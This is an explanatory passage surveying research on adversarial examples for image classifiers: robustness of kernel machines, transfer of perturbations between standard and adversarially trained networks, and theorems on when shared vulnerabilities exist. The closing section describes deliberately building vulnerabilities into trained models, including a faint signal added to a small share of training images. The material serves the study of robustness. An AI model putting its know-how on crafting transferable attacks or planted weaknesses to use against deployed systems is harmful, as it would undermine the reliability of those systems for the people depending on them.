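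Some kernels are more robust but less accurate on unperturbed images. Gaussian logistic regression had 72.30% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but its accuracy on unperturbed images was 86.95%, nearly 7 points below the WideResNet's. On KMNIST, Laplacian ridge regression was 6 points less accurate than the WideResNet on unperturbed images and still trailed both convolutional networks at 8/255. It was more accurate than both at larger budgets, with 69.53% at 20/255.

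Comparing accuracies can mislead when the models get different images right. The researchers therefore took 388 Fashion-MNIST images that every model classified correctly and searched for the smallest perturbation of each image that would fool each model. For the median image, fooling Gaussian logistic regression took a larger perturbation than fooling even the adversarially trained LeNet and fully connected network, so its robustness doesn't come from having an easier set of images.

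On CIFAR-10 the evidence is weaker and mixed. The study covers only five two-class tasks, such as airplanes against frogs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of them, by up to 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel machines under l2 attacks and better under l-infinity attacks. A fixed measure of pixel similarity may work well on simple images, while the learned filters of a convolutional network may help more on photographs.

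A model can also look robust because its gradients are a poor guide for the attack. The researchers checked for this by also attacking the kernel machines using only queries, not gradients. If the query attack lowered accuracy more than PGD, the gradients would be hiding weaknesses. Laplacian ridge regression showed no sign of this on Fashion-MNIST at 8/255, where accuracy was 78.63% under the query attack and 66.33% under PGD. Classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features did show it. On KMNIST at 8/255, one such classifier kept 84.62% accuracy under PGD but only 30.12% under the query attack.

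Passing this test is modest evidence, because the query attack estimated a gradient in 784 dimensions from only 16 random directions (32 for logistic regression). The researchers acknowledge that attacks designed for networks might make kernel machines look more robust than they are, though they think this is unlikely.

### The effect of learning more from the same images

The recursive feature machines in the same study allow a closer comparison, because the researchers could measure one kernel before and after it learned features. On SVHN, the photographed house numbers, feature learning raised a Gaussian kernel's accuracy from 62.56% to 82.46%. Under attack the benefit soon disappeared:

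| Budget per pixel | With learned features | Fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.46% | 62.56% |
| 1/255 | 71.10% | 58.22% |
| 2/255 | 56.59% | 53.86% |
| 4/255 | 36.08% | 46.01% |
| 8/255 | 21.29% | 34.44% |

At perturbation sizes of 4/255 and above, the machine that had learned more from the images was less accurate. One would expect this if images of house numbers contain useful but fragile patterns that the fixed kernel mostly ignores. Laplacian feature machines also generally became less robust as feature learning continued and they came to rely on different patterns in the same images.

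### Slightly robust source networks

Changing the training method also changes which perturbations transfer. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ten ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and nine with adversarial training at l2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. A budget of 0.1 is tiny for images as large as these, changing each pixel value by less than a tenth of a brightness level if spread evenly.

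They assigned each of 1,000 images, one per class, a randomly chosen wrong class as its target. Their attack ran for 300 steps within 16/255, using momentum and randomly resized copies of the image to improve transfer. The table gives the percentage of all 1,000 adversarial examples that the target network put in the chosen class. ViT and the version of CLIP they attacked are both vision transformers, but CLIP did not learn from ImageNet labels.

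| Target | Source: standard | Source: budget 0.1 | Source: budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Adversarially training the source model with small perturbations improved transfer to every target, but perturbations that were too large reduced it again. The best perturbation budget was about 0.1 for convolutional targets and somewhat higher for transformers. The source model with standard training transferred poorly even to ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of its own architecture, so similar layers and the same training images weren't enough for strong targeted transfer.

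Springer and colleagues also tested how much the networks' internal features overlap. They perturbed one image until the source's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to a second image, then measured how similarly the target's last hidden layer responded to the two. With a standard source, the average cosine similarity in VGG-16 was 0.333. It rose to 0.528 with a source adversarially trained at 0.1 and fell back to 0.333 with one trained at 5. In ViT, it rose from 0.066 to 0.206 and then fell to 0.086.

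They concluded that standard networks share only some of their features, while a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every network they tested. A very robust network ignores many fragile patterns that standard networks use, so attacks on it don't change those patterns. The rise and fall in similarity supports this interpretation, but the absolute values are weaker evidence because the paper doesn't report the similarity for unaltered pairs of images.

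The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10. In ViT, the similarity rose from 0.269 to 0.375 at a budget of 0.03, then fell to 0.134 at a budget of 1. The convolutional targets in that experiment started from ImageNet weights, so they had not learned from CIFAR-10 alone.

### Smoothness and shared gradients on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explained the peak as a trade-off between two properties of the source network. The first is smoothness, or how slowly the loss gradient changes as the image changes. They measured it by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, where a smaller value means a smoother network. A perturbation computed on a smooth network depends less on local bumps in the loss that other networks don't have. The second property is the cosine between the source's gradient and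 the target's.

Adversarial training with a small budget made the source much smoother and reduced the cosine only a little, so transfer improved. Larger budgets added little more smoothness, but the cosine kept falling. Zhang and colleagues attribute that fall to adversarial training replacing natural images with perturbed ones that lie outside the natural distribution.

They also trained ResNet-18 sources on CIFAR-10 in other ways, with three random starts for each. The table gives average success rates for untargeted PGD at 8/255. They count a transfer as successful when both networks classify the original image correctly and misclassify the perturbed one.

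| Source training | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | 71.4% | 80.1% | 93.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 97.5% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 99.6% |
| Strong CutMix | 19.5% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 22.6% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation does not change the training images, so the gain from 71.4% to 94.1% on VGG-16 comes from the training method. The gain also fits the later finding by Crawford and colleagues that this method removes most weaknesses peculiar to one network but leaves the non-robust features as fragile as before. An attack on a network trained this way can therefore exploit little besides those features.

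CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, which changes the training data. Its very low rates therefore aren't evidence against the data explanation and might support it. Zhang and colleagues found that CutMix and similar methods reduce gradient similarity, but most of them also made the CIFAR-10 sources less smooth, so the changed images may not explain the whole drop.

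### Robust sources and robust targets

*Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) extends the comparison to robust targets. The researchers computed perturbations on four small architectures and tested them on eight larger ones, with a standard and an adversarially trained version of each. They used 2,000 ImageNet images and an untargeted attack with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The paper reports the targets' average accuracy under attack. The table also gives their average accuracy on the same images without an attack, calculated from the paper's full results.

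| Source | Target | No attack | Under attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 42% |
| Standard | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 75% |
| Adversarially trained | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.2% | 20% |

The paper presents the last row as a paradox because robust networks seem especially good at fooling one another. Part of this comes from the robust targets' lower starting accuracy. Attacks from robust sources lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both kinds of target, 51 points for robust ones and 52 for standard ones. The contrast between sources is clearer, since attacks from standard sources lowered the robust targets' accuracy by only 16 points.

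The networks were also "robust" only in a limited sense, because they had trained against changes of up to 2/255 and the attack allowed changes of up to 16/255. An adversarially trained DenseNet-201 kept only 9.71% accuracy under white-box PGD at 5/255, so it could hardly have withstood a good attack at 16/255.

Architecture still affected transfer. Adversarial examples from a standard DenseNet-121 cut a standard DenseNet-201's accuracy to 8.45%, compared with 11.95% for examples from an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. Against a standard ViT, which has a quite different design, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 was a much better source, leaving 34.60% accuracy compared with 53.05%. Transfer between robust networks was also strongest within the same type of architecture. Examples from convolutional networks left robust convolutional targets with 9.0% accuracy on average, but left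 the robust transformer with 19.3%.

To explain the results, the researchers used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction by adding up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. On a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and parts of the background. An attack on the robust network would therefore disturb the parts of the bird that other networks also use. This agrees with the overlap that Springer and colleagues measured, but it rests on a few example images. The attack also follows integrated gradients, which might favour source networks with cleaner attributions. A comparison using ordinary PGD would test that.

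Transfer at a budget of 16/255 may also not be evidence of a shared vulnerability. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that an untargeted perturbation this large can damage an image enough to cause errors even in models that share no adversarial direction. They recommend a budget of 4/255, or targeted attacks, which must make the model predict a chosen class. The objection largely doesn't apply to the results of Springer and colleagues, whose attacks were targeted, because general damage would rarely make a model predict one particular class out of 1,000. The results in *Defense That Attacks* also count against the objection, because perturbations from standard source models had little effect on robust targets despite having the same budget per pixel.

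In their stricter tests, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that attacks transferred weakly between a standard and a robust network of the same architecture, but could transfer better between robust networks of different architectures. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training changed the decision boundary far more than the choice of architecture did.

### One dataset, three learners

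These results are consistent with the claim that the data determines which directions are available, while the model and training method determine how much the model relies on each. They rule out the stronger claim that data alone determines vulnerability.

Suppose each image consists of two numbers, each of which predicts the label perfectly. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is +0.1 and −0.1 for the same classes. A fragile classifier weights them 1 and 9, a mixed one 1 and 1, and a robust one 1 and 0. All three are 100% accurate. For the image (1, 0.1), the fragile classifier's score is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Its weight vector has length √82, or 9.06, so the image is 1.9/9.06 = 0.21 from the boundary.

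The table lists the l2 norm a perturbation needs to change each target model's prediction when the attacker moves the image in the direction opposite to the source model's weights.

| Source | Fragile target | Mixed target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 0.21 | 1.00 | 9.06 |
| Mixed | 0.27 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Robust | 1.90 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

The white-box results, on the diagonal, differ almost fivefold even though the data is the same, much as the models differed on Fashion-MNIST. The data still sets a limit, because the two classes are 2.01 apart and no classifier can keep its boundary more than about 1.005 from both.

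The other cells resemble the results of the transfer experiments. Attacks from the fragile classifier barely affect the robust one, just as attacks from standard networks barely affect robust networks. Attacks from the mixed classifier transfer best overall because it relies on both numbers, so its perturbations disturb whichever one the target uses. Attacks from slightly robust networks may transfer well for the same reason.

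Real images contain many more patterns, and several may be equally useful. Two standard networks can therefore rely on partly different ones, as the weak feature overlap in the 2021 experiments suggests. Adversarial training discourages the use of fragile patterns, which leaves fewer available, so two robust networks are more likely to rely on the same ones. If so, the data supplies the patterns, and the training method makes the networks' weaknesses more alike by limiting which patterns they use.

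## What can be proved about when adversarial examples transfer

A theorem about transfer applies to every model that meets its assumptions, not just to the networks and images tested in an experiment. The existing theorems assume models or data much simpler than a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, but they still show which assumptions are enough to make two models share a weakness.

### Two networks that compute the same function

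Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start with two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The first network turns an image x into a representation φ(x), a list of internal activations, and applies a weight vector w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Its score is

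(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x) = f(x)

This holds for every input, including perturbed ones, so any change to the pixels has the same effect on both networks' outputs, even if none of their internal activations match. The rotation of superposed features is a special case.

An attack that changes the activations directly behaves differently. Adding a vector v to the representation raises the first score by w·v and the second by w·Qv. If Q is a random rotation and v is the most damaging vector for the first network, the ratio of the second effect to the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This ratio averages zero, and its mean absolute value is about √(2/(πH)) for H activations, or 3.5% when H = 512.

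Gupta and colleagues checked this on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds. Pixel perturbations succeeded about as often on other networks as on the ones they were made for, or slightly less often. Hidden-layer perturbations succeeded much less often on other networks, although those at the first layer sometimes transferred.

A LeNet and a WideResNet never compute exactly the same function, but the argument also has an approximate form. If two models' scores differ by at most τ on every input within the budget, a perturbation that pushes the first model's score more than τ past the boundary also changes the second model's answer. However, test accuracy only shows how well the models agree on real images, so a proof of transfer needs a further assumption that extends this agreement to nearby inputs.

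### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, put that assumption on the images. They suppose that a generator g produces each image from a list z of d independent Gaussian numbers, and that nearby lists give similar images:

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖)

Here ω is an increasing function that describes how smooth the generator is. Let f and h be any two classifiers that disagree on at most a share δ of the generated images. Suppose also that no class makes up more than ½ − δ of f's answers. Then the share of images for which a single perturbation of length at most η changes both answers is at least

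1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2δ

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set contains at least half the probability of a standard Gaussian distribution, then at least 97.7% of the probability lies in the set or within a distance of 2 from it. In 100 dimensions, a typical z has a length of about 10, so a distance of 2 is fairly short.

For each label i, the assumption on class sizes implies that the set of all z to which neither classifier assigns i has at least half of the probability, so most of the other points are close to this set. If both classifiers assign i to one of those nearby points, a short move into the set changes both labels. Because the generator is smooth, the resulting change to the image is also small.

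The 2δ term accounts for images on which the classifiers already disagree. If f labels an image 3 and h labels it 5, the proof has to exclude that image once for label 3 and again for label 5, so each disagreement counts twice. Two classifiers that each misclassify 4% of the images disagree on at most 8%, so the term is at most 16%. For a move of length 2 in z, the rest of the formula gives 83%, so at least 67% of the images have a shared perturbation.

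This proof doesn't use the correct labels. In this proof, the shared vulnerability comes from the shape of the image distribution, so the explanation lies in the data but doesn't require non-robust features. The theorem also applies when h is a person. A perturbation that also changes the person's answer is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, so the result matters only if η is too small to change that answer.

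To see how small the bound is in practice, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 Gaussian inputs on SVHN and CIFAR-10 and estimated ω. The next table gives the perturbation length that is enough to change the classifier's answer for a quarter of the images, measured as a share of the typical image's length. The bound applies to any single classifier.

| Dataset | Classifier | Bound | Measured |
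|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two-layer LeNet | 0.36 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, standard training | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The standard WideResNet was 500 times as fragile as the bound requires, so most of its vulnerability must have another cause. Part of the gap may come from a conservative estimate of ω. Real images also follow the generator's distribution only approximately. Fawzi and colleagues extended their single-classifier bound to that case but did not extend the transfer theorem.

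Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a shared perturbation exists. An attacker who has only f might find a different perturbation that doesn't affect h.

### Linear classifiers that separate the same points

Charles and colleagues proved a result for linear classifiers without assuming anything about how the images arise. Suppose a flat boundary can separate the two classes in a training set. Of all such boundaries, one has the widest margin, γ\*, between itself and the nearest training point. Let w\* be its weight vector, scaled to length 1. If a training point moves far enough along w\* towards the other class, every linear classifier that separates the training set will misclassify it.

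The proof uses a standard fact about w\*, which is that it equals Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ for some coefficients αᵢ ≥ 0 with Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other separating classifier, with weights w and offset b,

w · w\* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0

Adding b to each term doesn't change the sum, because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. The sum is positive because the classifier gets every xᵢ right. Moving against w\* therefore always lowers the score, and moving along it always raises it. This is consistent with the earlier example of two separating classifiers whose own weight vectors don't fool each other, because w\* is a third direction that fools both.

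The same calculation shows that if w has length 1 and its classifier has margin γ, the cosine between w and w\* is at least γ/γ\*. Classifiers whose margins are close to the widest possible must therefore have similar weights, so ordinary attacks will transfer between them.

Changing the output of a classifier with a small margin may take a very long perturbation. For example, if the points (0, 1) and (10, 1) have label +1 and (0, −1) has label −1, then w\* is (0, 1). A classifier with weights proportional to (1, 0.1) also separates the points, but (10, 1) has to move 101 along the shared direction before its predicted label changes. This is a counterexample to the statement by Charles and colleagues that one length is enough for every separating classifier and every training point.

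They also covered classifiers that make some errors and learn from different samples of n images each. Suppose each classifier gives the right answer with a score of at least 1 on a share 1 − ρ of its own training images. With high probability, a single direction then works for both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

images from each sample, where B limits the length of the weight vectors and R the length of the images. The idea is that each classifier also gets most of the other's training images right, so the first theorem applies to the images that both get right. With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.02, the guarantee is empty unless BR is below about 42. Pairs of MNIST digits such as 3 and 7 come close to meeting the other assumptions, because linear classifiers separate them with an error of about 2%. CIFAR-10 fits much less well, since linear classifiers make many more errors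 on it.

### Simple networks with one convex region

For neural networks, Charles and colleagues needed a strong restriction. Their networks have two layers and no negative weights in the output layer, so the score is

Σ vᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with every vᵢ ≥ 0

The network answers +1 if the score exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The inputs with the answer −1 then form a convex region, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the region stays inside it. Let p and q be training images with labels −1 and +1. For every such network that classifies both correctly, moving any input with the answer −1 far enough in the direction q − p changes the answer to +1.

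To see why, suppose that some input could move in this direction forever without leaving the region. In a convex region of this kind, p could then do the same. But moving from p in this direction leads to q, which lies outside the region.

Linear classifiers also divide the inputs into convex regions, so the direction q − p fools them too. But a direction that fools a linear classifier may not fool a network. The network in the paper's numerical example misclassifies two of its three training points, but a simpler example shows this correctly. If (−1, 1) and (1, 1) have the label +1 and (0, −1) has the label −1, then w\* is again (0, 1). A network with the score max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), which equals |x₁|, and a threshold of ½ classifies all three points correctly. Moving (0, −1) upwards, along w\*, doesn't change x₁, so the network's output stays the same. This matches the asymmetry in the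 paper's MNIST experiment, where perturbations from networks fooled linear machines more often than the reverse.

The theorem does not limit the size of the perturbation. Moving p by the full length of q − p replaces it with q, a real image of the other class. The theorem also does not apply to LeNet or WideResNet, because they have negative weights and more layers, and their regions need not be convex.

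### Shifting images along the difference between class means

A theorem in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* concerns one particular perturbation, which an attacker can compute without any model. Let m be half the difference between the average image with label +1 and the average image with label −1. The perturbation moves each image a distance ε towards the other class's average:

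r = −ε · y · m/‖m‖

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, y·f(x) is positive when the answer is correct. If the two classes are of equal size, the average of y·f(x) is w·m. The perturbation lowers y·f(x) by ε(w·m)/‖m‖ for every image, so the average reaches zero when ε = ‖m‖. This is true for any w with w·m > 0, so once ε exceeds ‖m‖, every such classifier gets some of the images wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues extended this to any model with a score w·φ(x) + b, which includes neural networks. Let m_φ be half the difference between the two classes' average representations, and Δ the cosine between w and m_φ. They split the perturbation's effect on the representation into two parts:

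φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α m_φ + β m_φ⊥

The vector m_φ⊥ is at right angles to m_φ and has the same length. The theorem assumes that Δ is much larger than the model's error rate and that

average of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × average of |β|

Under these conditions, the perturbation fools the model on at least some images. The 1 comes from the linear argument applied to the representation. The other term is needed because the sideways movement β may undo part of the effect.

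The proof incorrectly limits the cosine between w and the sideways direction to 1 − Δ, when the correct limit is √(1 − Δ²). The factor in front of |β| should therefore be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ, which makes the condition stricter. For the quadratic model in the next table, the factor rises from 0.96 to 1.69. The linear case is unaffected because β is zero.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the perturbation on MNIST 3s and 7s with ε = 4. The last column shows whether the model met the condition as they stated it.

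| Model | Accuracy, no perturbation | Accuracy, shifted images | Δ | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Two of the models did worse than guessing on images that people can still read, although some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit. When the same models were trained on all ten digits, their accuracies ranged from 2% (linear) to 66% (convolutional) after a similar shift of 0.3 per pixel. So averages of the training images are enough to find a weakness that quite different models share.

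The convolutional network was the most resistant and didn't meet the condition, so the theorem is probably least informative about models such as LeNet and WideResNet. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the perturbation on CIFAR-10.

### An altered MNIST on which attacks don't transfer

Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether adversarial examples must transfer between any two models that are accurate but not robust. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, f(x) = xᵀAx + b, on the 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples of length 4 transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

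They next altered two pixels, a and b, near the centre of every image, allowing negative values. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so the product ab is negative for 3s and positive for 7s.

A linear model can't use this pattern. If the two versions of each digit are equally common, a and b each average zero in both classes, so neither pixel predicts the label by itself. The linear model still has to rely on the shape of the digit. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, and the product ab predicts the label perfectly.

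Both models were still vulnerable, but to different perturbations. An ordinary gradient attack on the digit's shape fooled the linear model but not the quadratic one. Reversing the sign of one central pixel reverses the sign of the product ab and fools the quadratic model, but hardly affects the linear one. (The paper describes flipping both pixels, which would leave the product unchanged.) Fooling both models required combining the two perturbations.

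In this counterexample, both models are accurate and vulnerable, but adversarial examples made for either model don't fool the other, so vulnerability alone doesn't imply transfer. Both models were also trained on the same images, so a shared dataset doesn't guarantee transfer either. The label could be predicted from the altered data in two ways, and the model class determined which one each model used.

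The construction is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has this property. They also compared only linear and quadratic models. A LeNet and a WideResNet could probably both learn the product of two pixels, in which case this dataset wouldn't prevent adversarial examples from transferring between them.

### Networks that gradient descent can reach

The counterexample allows either a linear or a quadratic learner. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) fixes the model class and the training method as well as the data, and proves a much stronger conclusion. Its theorem covers two-layer networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It assumes that the training images are nearly at right angles to one another.

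Under these conditions, one perturbation fools every two-layer network that gradient flow might converge to, whatever its random starting weights. The perturbation depends only on the training set. More robust networks exist for the same data, but gradient flow doesn't converge to them.

The proof starts from an earlier result that, once gradient flow has reached a small training loss, the direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. It is therefore enough to show that every network satisfying those conditions is vulnerable to the same perturbation. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result, again with one perturbation for all the networks, and notes that no choice of network width avoids the vulnerability.

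These theorems come closest to explaining transfer between networks with different random starts. In them, the perturbation comes from the data, but the training method makes every network vulnerable to it. But the assumption about right angles describes MNIST poorly. MNIST pixel values are never negative, so any two digits with overlapping strokes have a positive inner product. The theorem needs its assumptions only for the training points nearest the boundary, which reduces this problem a little. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with more than two layers.

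### Random convolutional networks

Networks can also be vulnerable before they are trained on any data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves this for convolutional networks with random weights, using an isoperimetric inequality for rotations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) shows that much smaller perturbations are enough and that an attacker can find them in a single gradient step.

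Their theorem applies to any fixed input whose entries are between −1 and 1. With at least 95% probability over the random weights, one gradient step of bounded length changes the sign of the network's output. If most entries of the input are well away from zero, the step is about 1/√N of the input's length, where N is the number of entries. For a CIFAR image, 1/√3,072 is about 1.8%, though the theorem multiplies this by an unspecified constant. Even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of about this order.

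The proof combines three facts about the network's output H, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at the original input is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient there has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 over that whole distance. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

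The assumptions don't fit ordinary image networks. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes the usual ReLU, max(0, z), but not its smooth variants. The number of layers must be constant, and the number of channels can't grow too quickly from one layer to the next. Every layer, including the input, needs a number of channels proportional to the logarithm of the number of pixel positions. With the constants in the proof, a three-layer network on 32 × 32 images would need over 1,700 channels, while CIFAR images have three and MNIST images have one. The constants are probably far from the best possible, and the result is about very large inputs.

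These networks are untrained, so their vulnerability comes from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights, not from patterns in training data. Daniely and Mehalel prove that some small perturbation works for nearly every such network, but it can be a different perturbation for each one. If two networks have independent random weights, their gradients will typically be almost at right angles in high dimensions. Adversarial examples should therefore hardly transfer between two untrained networks, although both are vulnerable.

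### Adding a vulnerability to a trained model

Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, made trained models more vulnerable without changing their answers on real images. Suppose that u is a direction of length 1 in which the images don't vary at all, so that u·x = 0 for every image. MNIST has such directions, because some pixels near the edge are always black. Replace a linear classifier's weights w with

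w′ = w + k·u

For every real image, w′·x = w·x, so accuracy stays the same. But the distance from an image to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w′‖, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. Tanay and colleagues raised k from 0 to 100 in a logistic regression classifier trained on 3s and 7s. The error rate stayed at 2.0% while the perturbations needed to fool the classifier kept shrinking.

Real images usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so the experiment on a four-layer network trained on SVHN used the 32 directions with the least variation. Changing the first layer's weights along these directions left test accuracy at 92.0% but reduced the median l2 length of a successful perturbation from 1.5 to 0.067.

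The method also shows that two models can give the same score to every real image even though small adversarial perturbations don't transfer between them. Let w have length 1, and let u₁ and u₂ be two unused directions at right angles to w and to each other. One classifier has the weights w + 10u₁ and the other w + 10u₂. For an image with a score of 1, each classifier has an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.1. A perturbation computed on the first classifier must have a length of about 10 to fool the second, which is about 100 times as long. The perturbations fail to transfer because they move the image to inputs that never occur in the data, where the two classifiers can differ.

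Tanay and colleagues also trained a WideResNet, WRN-16-8, to respond to a faint signal added to some CIFAR-10 training images. The signal lay in directions that account for only 0.5% of the variation in the data. Adding it to just 0.1% of the images made the network highly vulnerable to it, while accuracy on normal images remained around 95%. So a convolutional network can learn to use directions in which images barely vary, if the training data contains a useful signal there.

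Ordinary training can leave a similar weakness without anyone planting it. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that two-layer networks trained on images confined to a linear subspace have large gradients in directions perpendicular to it. One small perturbation in such a direction can fool the network on many images. Each gradient step changes a first-layer unit's weights only by a combination of training images, so the weights in the perpendicular directions keep their random starting values. The data determines which directions remain untrained, but a network with different starting weights would be sensitive to different perturbations in those directions.
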